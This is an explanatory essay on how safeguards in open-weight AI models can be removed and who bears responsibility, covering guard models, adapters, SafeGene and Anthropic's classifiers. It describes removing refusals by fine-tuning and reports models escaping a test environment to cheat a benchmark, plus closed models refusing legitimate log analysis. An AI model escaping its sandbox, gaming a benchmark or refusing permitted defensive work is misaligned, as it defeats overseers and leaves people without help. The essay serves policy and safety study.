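# Removable AI safeguards and who is responsible when they are removed

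## Removable safeguards and the people who handle a model

In August 2022 the London company Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion, a downloadable model that makes pictures from written descriptions. It came with a filter that blocked sexual images, which the company told users they could readily adjust in its post *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Users could also remove the filter, as a column in the Taipei Times (2022) noted the same week, and the model would still make pictures.

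That filter was a safeguard, any measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are separate software that runs beside a model. Others come from training and exist only as a pattern in the numbers that make up the model. Once a developer has published those numbers, people who download them can disable both kinds, which raises the question of who should answer for any harm that follows. Some would hold responsible whoever removed the safeguard or ran the altered model. Others would hold the developer responsible for publishing the model knowing it could be altered, and others again would divide responsibility by what each party could control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than a hundred experts, list the question among those policymakers have yet to resolve.

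### Where a safeguard sits

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model huge quantities of text or pictures and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its output. Running the model means passing an input through a series of calculations that use those weights. Anyone with the weights file and a suitable computer can therefore run the model without the developer's help.

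They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This costs very little compared with building a model from scratch. Most fine-tuning is harmless. Bengio and colleagues mention people who adapt published models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking.

Developers also use fine-tuning for safety. In refusal training, they train a model further so that it declines harmful requests, usually by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This somewhat changes the values of the numbers that make up the model, but not how many there are. No separate file or line of code contains the refusals. Bengio and colleagues describe such safeguards as "baked into" the model.

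An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes how a model behaves while leaving the original weights unchanged. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which stores its changes in compressed form as pairs of small matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, a LoRA adapter of a typical small size adds one 4,096-by-8 matrix and one 8-by-4,096 matrix. Together these hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original matrix. When the model runs, the computer multiplies the two small matrices together and adds the product to the original. Removing the adapter restores the original model, so if a developer puts safety training into an adapter, removing the adapter removes that training too.

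A guard model is a classifier, entirely separate from the model it protects, that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever breaks a policy. Stable Diffusion's filter did this for pictures by checking each finished image and blocking those it classed as sexual. In the *stable-diffusion-v1-4* listing on Hugging Face, the main website for downloading models, the filter has its own folder, next to the folders for the parts that read the text and draw the image. That folder contains the filter's own weights file, which is 1.22 gigabytes.

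Stability AI took a different approach with version 2, released that November. It left nude images out of the training data, a method called data filtering, so that the model itself would be worse at producing them. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic pictures, because a model that could make both was a recipe for disaster. Many users were angry. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Mostaque replied in part that they could fine-tune the model on such content themselves. The company had moved its safeguard from outside the model to inside it, but its founder still assumed that users could reverse the effect.

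### Separable and removable

Separable safeguards are easy to confuse with removable ones. A safeguard is separable if it is in an identifiable part that someone can take out while the rest works as before. It is removable if someone can easily disable it, whether or not it is in a separate part.

Some safeguards are separable, meaning they can be removed without changing the model itself. Stable Diffusion's first filter was one of these. Refusal training is not separable, because it works by changing the model's weights. Nobody can delete it as a file, but anyone who holds the weights can alter them, and enough change of the right sort leaves a model that no longer refuses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, judge that this holds for every model, given enough fine-tuning on enough data. They expect protective techniques,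 at most, to make the work sufficiently burdensome. They add that external filters are trivial to disable for a user who has the model.

Training may gather refusals into a compact part of the network, though this needs to be tested by experiment. If it does, the contrast between trained refusals and separable safeguards would be less sharp than it looks from the outside. Whether a safeguard is separable also depends on how the developer packages it. A safety adapter shipped as its own file is separable, but the developer can instead merge it permanently into the weights before release. The model then behaves the same way, but there is no longer a separate file that someone could leave out.

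Whether a safeguard can be removed depends on who controls its parts as much as on how they fit together. Companies that run chatbots on their own computers often add separate guard models. The company's engineers could quickly switch a guard off, but a customer using the chatbot through a web page cannot.

The effects of removing a safeguard are easier to know when it is a separate component. The developer can test the model without it before release and see exactly what users will have once they remove it, and people can hardly remove it by accident. Safety that is trained into the model can be weakened accidentally, even by harmless fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe as released. A firm that fine-tunes a model only to write better medical notes may make it refuse less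 often without noticing.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a developer can do about any of this depends mainly on where the weights are. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts, repair faults and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights, and the developer sees none of it.

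Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version for all users. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies they had already downloaded.

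Websites that distribute weights can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users. It does much less to stop determined users, who may already have a copy or find one elsewhere.

Several arrangements fall between these two. Some companies keep the weights but let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an online service, and researchers have used such services to weaken safeguards. The company still has the altered model on its own machines and can inspect it or shut it down. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach licences that restrict use. "Open-weight" therefore does not mean the same as "open source", although the press often calls any downloadable model open source.

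Any rule about responsibility would also have to take the benefits of openness into account. Bengio and colleagues point out that published weights let researchers examine a model closely, let people keep sensitive data on their own devices, and give poorer institutions access to systems they could never afford to train. The freedom to modify a model makes these uses possible, but it also lets someone remove a safeguard.

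### From developer to user

Several parties may handle an open-weight model between its training and the harm it contributes to. The *developer* trains the model and releases its weights. A *host*, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes the files. A *modifier* changes the weights to make a *derivative*, then uses it or passes it on. A *deployer* runs a model in a product or service, and a *user* sends it requests.

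In a hypothetical case, Firm A trains a chatbot model to refuse dangerous medical requests and publishes the weights, together with a guard model that checks the answers. B downloads both, disables the guard, fine-tunes the chatbot model until it stops refusing, and uploads the modified model to a hosting site under a new name. Firm C finds it there, likes how direct it is, and builds a paid health-advice app on it without adding a guard. D, a customer, asks the app how far it is safe to exceed the stated dose of a painkiller. The app gives a figure, and D follows it and ends up in hospital. A's original model would have declined to give a figure and told D to ring a doctor.

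Small changes to the story make a large difference. B might have labelled the derivative as having no safeguards, or not mentioned it. C might or might not have tested it. A might have shipped the model with no trained-in refusals and relied on the guard alone. D might have used the answer to hurt someone else, adding a further victim. One person can also fill several roles. Somebody who switched off Stable Diffusion's filter at home and then typed in a request was modifier, deployer and user at once.

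Real chains can be longer than this one. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across national borders, while the makers of a closed model tend to be more coordinated. A longer chain gives a single actor more chances to introduce a harmful behaviour and makes it harder to work out who did.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

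To ask who is "responsible" for D's injury is to ask at least three things, and they need not have the same answer.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European Union institutions, Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine or a damaged reputation. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible and that openness alone is not enough. By this test, Firm A is transparent when it publishes its safety results, but it is accountable only if someone can demand a better explanation and the firm may face consequences depending on its answer.

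Policy documents often use "accountability" more loosely. In *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the term includes the expectation that organisations will keep their systems working properly from design to operation and be able to show that they have. Bovens's narrower sense is more useful for removed safeguards because applying it requires asking which forum, if any, could call B to account.

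Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters after an injury, is about who deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry traces two conditions for it to Aristotle: the act must be up to the person, and the person must be aware of what they are doing or bringing about. Beckers's *Moral responsibility for AI systems* starts from two similar conditions, that the action caused the outcome and that the agent was aware, in some form, of the action's possible moral consequences.

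B easily meets both conditions. If B had instead been the firm that wanted tidier medical notes, and had weakened the model's refusals without knowing it, the second condition would be in doubt, and the question would be whether B should have checked. Firm A's own version would have protected D, but when A published the weights, it could foresee that somebody would remove the safeguards. Mostaque told the Taipei Times columnist that he expected 99 percent of Stable Diffusion's users to mean well. A developer who thinks that way foresees some misuse, but not by anyone in particular. Disagreements about A's share of the blame are often about how much that kind of foresight should count.

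The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* entry notes that "responsibility" sometimes concerns fault and punishment after an accident and sometimes the duties a person has from now on. In the second sense, C is responsible for looking after its customers for as long as it runs the app, whoever is to blame for what has already happened.

Legal liability is narrower still. The OECD uses the term for the adverse legal consequences of what someone did or failed to do. In a case like D's, that mostly means paying compensation. Someone can be liable without being to blame. In some circumstances, for example, a seller must pay for a defect it could not have discovered.

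Blame, legal liability and the duty to explain can therefore fall on different parties. B may be the most to blame and yet be an anonymous account in another country, with no money and beyond the reach of any court or regulator. C took D's payment and is the easiest to find and sue, even if it didn't know what B had done to the model. A might owe D nothing in law and still have to explain to a regulator why it released a model whose safeguards were so easy to remove.

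Developers sometimes try to assign responsibility in advance through a licence. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under a licence that it described as focused on ethical and legal use "as your responsibility", and required anyone who distributed the model to include the licence. These terms pass responsibility to each new recipient as long as distributors include them, but someone willing to remove a filter can also leave out the licence.

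## How separate safety components work

Anyone who downloads a model can leave out its separate safeguards. Engineers still build them, mostly because companies that run their own models find them easier to maintain than behaviour spread through billions of weights.

### The engineering case for separation

A company can update a separate safety component without changing the model. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) contrast this with refusal training in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that a developer who relies on refusal training must retrain and redeploy the whole model to address a new threat. This overstates the difficulty a little, because fine-tuning takes little compute. But any change to the weights can affect unrelated behaviour, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

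In June 2026 Anthropic replaced a separate safeguard within three weeks. It had just released Claude Fable 5, a hosted model protected partly by classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity work in requests and answers. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the classifiers and got the model to identify several software flaws. After learning of this, the US government put export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and the model returned the next day. Some users thought it had become less intelligent. The software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside testing firm soon traced this to a classifier that was passing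 the hardest tasks to a weaker model, while Fable 5's weights were unchanged.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one. A developer can correct that kind of mistake separately too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for both medicine and weapons.

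Separate safety components also let several organisations use one model under different rules. A poison-control centre would want the model to answer a question about a lethal dose, while a homework service for children would not. They can share the model if each writes its own filter, but each would need its own version if safety were built into the weights.

Separation may also preserve the model's ordinary performance. Refusal training affects all of a model's answers, including those unrelated to safety, and often makes them slightly worse. Engineers call this loss the alignment tax. Krishna and colleagues measured it by giving safety training to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model that had none. Its score fell from 7.07 to 6.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and following instructions, and from 51 to 46 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A separate guard that acts only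 when it detects danger should leave all other answers unchanged.

The main drawback is the extra computation. A guard model as large as the model it protects roughly doubles the computation for each answer. Krishna and colleagues note that companies therefore often use a smaller and less accurate guard, especially where the model runs on a customer's own device.

### Disentangled Safety Adapters

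Apple's Disentangled Safety Adapter is meant to provide the benefits of a separate guard model without the extra computation. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers that encodes some of the text's meaning. An ordinary guard model processes the text again from the beginning, whereas the adapter, a small network that runs beside the main model, uses the numbers the layers have already produced.

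Apple's adapters read from the main model, which the researchers call the base model, but unlike a LoRA adapter, they never alter its calculations. The main model therefore produces exactly what it would have produced alone.

Krishna and colleagues first used the adapters as guards. They tried several designs on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The simplest takes a weighted sum of the numbers from one layer. The most elaborate is a small version of the base model, with layers a sixteenth as wide, that reads from every layer of the original. They compared the adapters with small separate guards of 25 to 51 million weights, and with full-size separate guards made by fine-tuning a copy of the base model.

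They measured each guard by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a higher danger score to a randomly chosen bad example than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect guard has an AUC of 1. The ranges below cover all four base models, and the middle column shows the most elaborate adapter.

| What the guard had to detect | Small separate guard | Adapter | Full-size separate guard |
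|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Unsafe requests | 0.89–0.90 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Unsafe answers | 0.89–0.90 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Factual errors in summaries | 0.59–0.62 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.88–0.93 |

The adapters added less than 1% to the base model's computation, compared with 100% for a full-size guard. They added about 5% to the running time, in code that the researchers had not optimised for speed.

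Krishna and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 53% over small guards, but that figure is for detecting factual errors, which has little to do with harmful help. The gain in detecting unsafe requests and answers was 0.03 or 0.04. The comparison with full-size guards matters more. The adapter did slightly better on two of the base models and slightly worse on the other two, using a tiny fraction of the computing resources.

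The second use of the adapters is to change what the model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Apple's adapter produces its own set of scores, from training that favours safe answers, and the system mixes the two sets before it applies softmax:

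softmax[λ · base logits + (1 − λ) · adapter logits]

The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the system uses only the base model's scores, and at 0 only the adapter's.

Suppose that someone makes a dangerous request and that there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a helpful answer and one that begins a refusal. The base model gives a score of 2 to complying and 0 to refusing, while the adapter gives 0 to complying and 4 to refusing. With λ at 0.5, the mixed scores are 1 for complying and 2 for refusing, so the chance of a refusal is *e*² / (*e*¹ + *e*²), or about 73%.

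| λ | Mixed score for complying | Mixed score for refusing | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 12% |

The two outcomes are equally likely when λ is two thirds, and above that the system will probably comply. The base model and the adapter are the same in every row, so whoever sets λ decides whether the safeguard exists.

In tests, a single fixed λ worked rather poorly with the smallest adapters. At the best setting, the more refined of these cut Zephyr's score on StrongREJECT by only 45%. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests. Lower values of λ quickly degraded the model's ordinary answers. Krishna and colleagues got much better results by using two adapters together. When the first adapter classifies a request as safe, the system sets λ to 1 and the base model answers alone. When it classifies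 a request as unsafe, the system sets λ to 0 and the second adapter takes over.

With this arrangement, the StrongREJECT score fell from 0.58 to 0.04, while the model kept 98% of its MT-Bench score. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 15% to 74%. With ordinary safety training, the model reached the same StrongREJECT score and gave 66% safe responses on JailbreakBench, but kept only 90% of its MT-Bench score. The two adapters together added less than 2% to the computation.

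These are good results for a small addition, although they come from one model with 7 billion weights. StrongREJECT gives a low harm score to any useless answer, including a garbled one. Krishna and colleagues noticed that this had made an earlier version of their adapter look better than it was, so the JailbreakBench result is a useful second check. The arrangement also depends on its classifier, because any dangerous request that the classifier mistakes for a safe one goes straight to a base model that has had no safety training.

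Anyone who sets λ to 1 permanently is also left with a base model like that. Krishna and colleagues present adjustable strength as an advantage, and it is one for a company that runs its own model. But if the company published the weights and the adapters together, every recipient could adjust the strength too. The company could limit the effect by also training refusals into the base model, but that would bring back some of the alignment tax that the adapters were meant to avoid.

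### SafeGene

Each time a modifier fine-tunes a model, they can accidentally weaken its refusals. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) proposes an adapter that the modifier could attach after each round of fine-tuning instead of repeating the safety training.

To build the safety component, researchers start with two versions of the same model, one that refuses harmful requests and one whose refusals they have deliberately weakened. They freeze the weakened version and train LoRA adapters on all its layers until it responds to harmful requests as the safe version does. Training on harmless requests at the same time preserves the model's other abilities. The adapters hold much of the difference between the two versions in compressed form.

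Next they measure how differently each layer reacts to harmful and harmless text, and keep the adapters only in the layers where the difference is greatest. On the model they studied most closely, keeping adapters in 70% of the layers gave better results than keeping them in all layers, but removing more made the model less safe.

Finally, they attach the remaining adapters to a model fine-tuned for a particular task. Each layer gets one coefficient, α, which multiplies that layer's safety change, so a value of 1 keeps the change at its original strength and 0 turns it off. All the coefficients start at 1, and a short round of training on a few examples adjusts them to suit the new model. Training a new LoRA adapter would instead mean setting tens of thousands of numbers for each matrix.

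Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on what they count as five model families, three of them from Alibaba's Qwen series. They fine-tuned each model for four tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging whether a film review is favourable, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. They built the adapter once for each family and used it for all four tasks. Then they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, on three sets of requests. These are the averages:

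| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 43% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 51% | 29% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 42% | 33% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23% | 24% | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37% | 40% | 36% |
| All five | 32% | 40% | 28% |

Fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers by 7.7 percentage points, and SafeGene then lowered it by 11.5 points. The models' task accuracy was about 90% with or without the adapter. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model for which Wang and colleagues give the fullest comparison, SafeGene reduced harmful answers more than three earlier repair methods did.

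The benefit varied widely between models. Llama-3-8B improved by only 4.4 points, which left it about as safe as it had been before fine-tuning. Qwen3-1.7B was still less safe than its original version. On average, the models with SafeGene still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

That last figure depends heavily on how the answers are judged. Wang and colleagues used an automatic classifier to decide which answers were harmful, and it put the fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B at 43%. For this model, they also had a second AI model judge a sample of 2,400 answers from each version. It counted 56 harmful answers before fine-tuning, 80 after it and 11 with SafeGene, all below 4% of the sample. By both measures, fine-tuning made the model less safe and the adapter helped, but the rates differ too much for either to be a reliable guide to how often a customer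 would get a harmful answer.

The adapter can be reused with very little adjustment. When Wang and colleagues left all the coefficients at 1 and skipped the final training, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B was only 1 to 1.6 points higher. A firm could get most of the benefit by attaching the file. But the adapter works only on models with a compatible architecture, and the tests used single written requests, not long conversations or models that operate other software.

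The firm that wanted tidier medical notes could attach SafeGene's adapter and recover much of the safety its model had lost. SafeGene can't stop a modifier who wants the refusals gone, because that person would not attach the adapter.

### Guard models for open weights

Several developers of open-weight models also publish guard models. Krishna and colleagues mention Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. Most guard models are themselves language models fine-tuned to judge text. Meta has revised Llama Guard several times, and the fourth version, released in April 2025, checks images as well as text.

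OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes to match its open-weight gpt-oss models. Many guards learn during training which kinds of content to block. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer writes a policy in ordinary language and supplies it with the message to be checked, and the guard reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. The deployer can therefore change a rule by editing the policy, and the homework service and the poison-control centre could use the same guard, as well as the same model, with different policies.

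A deployer can also put a guard model around any model, including a derivative that no longer refuses anything, because the guard works on plain text. Apple's adapters are less flexible because each one works on the internal numbers of one particular model and has to be trained for it.

However, the deployer must download the guard, pay to run it on every message, connect it to the model and decide what happens when it flags a message. A deployer short of money or computing power has a reason to skip this work. Many models may therefore run without a guard even though nobody has removed one, as with Firm C, which never added one to its health-advice app.

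### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic uses separate safeguards to sell one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two share an underlying model and a price. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those fields.

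The arrangement began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when the safeguards on Fable 5 caught a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When the second pair came out in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described them as "two configurations" of one model, with direct access to Mythos limited to people and organisations Anthropic had vetted.

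Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests and reviews past use for patterns of misuse, as it explained in June. Fable and Mythos share a model, so any refusals that come from training are in both, and the difference between them has to come from parts outside the weights.

Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With this margin, a user who finds a small gap in the classifiers will usually reach only something inside the margin, such as routine security work, rather than the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that this would frustrate more users.

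The pair also allows an unusually clean measurement of how the safeguards affect performance, because any difference between the two must come from them. On Terminal-Bench, a test in which AI models carry out tasks by typing computer commands, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. paddo points out that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that had reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. So the engineers' claim that separate safeguards spare ordinary performance needs some qualification. The model loses none of its ability, but a customer with a difficult programming task may still get a worse answer. Handing requests to another model also carries risks. According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

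These safeguards are technically about as separable as safeguards can be, and Anthropic removes or relaxes some of them every time it gives a customer Mythos. But only Anthropic can do this, since a Fable user has no file to delete or λ to set. If Anthropic had published the weights, its vetting would mean little, because anyone could run the shared model without the classifiers.

A developer with this much control can also use it in ways that customers don't see. At the June launch, Anthropic's safeguards limited how much Fable 5 helped with building advanced language models, and users got no notice when this happened. The programmer Simon Willison described a huge outcry over the policy, which had appeared only in the system card, the long technical document released with the model. Anthropic apologised and said that from then on users would see when such a request went to Opus 4.8 instead.

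## The case for holding modifiers and deployers responsible

Anthropic can decide who gets Mythos because it keeps the weights. When a developer publishes the weights instead, each recipient decides whether to keep the safeguards and what to use the model for. Some companies, investors and researchers therefore think responsibility should fall on whoever removes a safeguard or puts the model to use. They regard a general-purpose model as a tool that does harm only in a particular setting. In the hypothetical case of D's overdose, B removed the refusals and C sold the result as health advice.

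### Models as general-purpose tools

Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor later vetoed, developed much of this argument in 2024. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compares a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, whose creator cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. Howard, who runs an AI research company, argues that if creators were liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. The education company DeepLearning.AI objected in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that the bill could make a builder liable when someone else used its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage, and argued that no builder could guarantee this would not happen.

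Howard would rather regulate how people use AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. Under that approach, C would have had duties to its customers from the day it launched a health app, whichever model it chose.

*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), proposes turning the idea into a legal rule. Courts would presume that a person who prompts a model to produce something unlawful is liable for it. Evidence could rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the developer had designed the product to do wrong. The firm, which invests in start-ups that the rule would protect, expects that developers could then get many lawsuits dismissed early and would be more willing to publish their models.

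The presumption fits a fraudster better than it fits D, who typed the prompt but is also the victim. A court would need another rule to decide whether A, B or C should pay. a16z accepts that medicine may need special rules, but does not say what they should be.

The comparison with a calculator also has limits. Unlike a calculator maker, Firm A trained its product to refuse some requests because it knew that some answers could hurt people. Its safeguards are evidence both that it took care and that it foresaw the danger. a16z wants the law to reward that care, and argues that building in protections should never increase a developer's liability.

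Lawyers often ask which party could have prevented a harm most cheaply, known as the least cost avoider. a16z considers the objection that this is usually the developer, because users cannot rewrite a model's weights. It replies that a developer could bring the risk close to zero only by making the model much less useful, for example by having it refuse to discuss whole subjects. For open-weight models, the objection's premise is false, because users can rewrite the weights. B could have prevented D's injury at no cost by leaving the refusals in place.

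Responsibility is less clear when a modifier weakens a safeguard by accident, as the firm that wanted tidier medical notes might. Such a firm doesn't make the decisive choice that the argument relies on. Testing the model would be a burden on the firm, but only the firm knows that the model has changed.

The US government has supported part of this position. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States could still enforce general laws, such as fraud laws, against developers and users. The protection would apply only if the third party broke the law, and B may not have broken any law by fine-tuning a model and posting it online.

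### Safety and context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest argument that harm depends on context. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious web page or attachment. The email itself may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model is never shown. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails altogether.

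Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with bioterrorism and disinformation. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist might ask about is ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to avoid ever helping one. Even a model that never wrote anything false could assist a disinformation campaign, because the campaigners could ask it to summarise real news stories and then add the misleading context themselves.

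Safety engineers already think this way about other machines. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, and calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models is mostly "upstream", meaning that researchers ask whether a model could escape human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever its eventual use.

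If safety depends on context, most defences belong outside the model. An email scanner can block a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who runs an open or closed model for others to monitor for misuse and report it. They think this is much easier than training a model to judge each request, because an investigator can look back over hundreds of requests from one account. In D's case, C would have this duty, since A never sees what C's customers type.

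Although Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports duties for deployers, it does not support immunity for developers. They think developers morally owe a share of the costs of misuse because developers profit from beneficial use, but the law has no way to make them pay it. They call the question of responsibility "extremely messy".

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also has less to do with removed safeguards than its title suggests. The phishing example concerns misuse that gets past a working safeguard. Removing refusal training mostly affects openly dangerous requests, which a model can often recognise without knowing anything about the user. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context and that models should refuse to produce it. They also exclude from their argument harm from relying on bad medical advice, where they say it does make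 sense to study the model. D's overdose is this kind of harm.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or setting around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right, and it means that a developer could also have duties of its own.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026 a large group of technology companies argued for open-weight models in a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft posted on its website. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir among the early signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that nobody can revoke or update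 open weights after release.

The signatories accept much of that point. They write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban. They argue that defenders of computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', that wide access lets more researchers find and repair faults, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions.

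The letter contains no theory of liability, and its concession about control could support either side. A developer that has lost control cannot prevent later misuse, which is a reason to hold modifiers and deployers responsible. But if the developer knows in advance that it will lose control, it also has a reason to take more care before it publishes.

An incident earlier that month gives some support to the claim about defenders. Axios reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. The closed models had failed to distinguish an investigator from an attacker, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The break-in itself fits the tool argument less easily, because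 no malicious user was directing the models.

The request to wait for demonstrated harms is the weakest part of the letter. Waiting works well when a company can repair or recall a product, but open weights have "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for a Brussels think tank. They argue that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

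Nvidia came closer to saying who should be responsible. Axios reports that, a few days after the letter, Nvidia wrote that the risks of misuse are not unique to open models and "must be managed wherever advanced AI is deployed". Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run models, so it benefits when more models are in use. Anthropic, which has been sceptical of the most capable open-weight models, makes money by selling access to closed ones.

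### Licences and acceptable use policies

Stability AI and other developers use licences to pass responsibility to the people who download their models. A licence gives legal permission to copy, change and share a model. It can also restrict what recipients may do with the model and state that the developer is not liable for what they do. Many developers also write an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses such as fraud or harassment.

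Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* includes such a policy. It also requires anyone who accepts the licence to cover Meta's costs from third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 has the same clause.

Even if Firm A had used a clause like this, D could still have sued A, because D never agreed to the licence. The clause would only have let A recover its costs from B afterwards, and only if B could pay.

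In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the licences, any use policies and the model cards (the descriptions published with models) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They found a card for 99.6% of the models and an explicit licence for 85%, but a use policy for only 21.2%.

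They also compared five of the best-known policies. All five forbid causing harm, breaking the law and deceiving people, but they differ in how they relate to the licence and in what happens after a violation.

| Model | Where the use policy is | Stated response to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Part of the licence | Ending the licence |
| Gemma (Google) | Part of the terms of use | Restricting use |
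| DeepSeek | Attached to the licence | Restricting use |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Separate, and not mentioned in the model cards | Warnings, removal and other steps |
| Stable Diffusion | Part of the licence | Restricting use |

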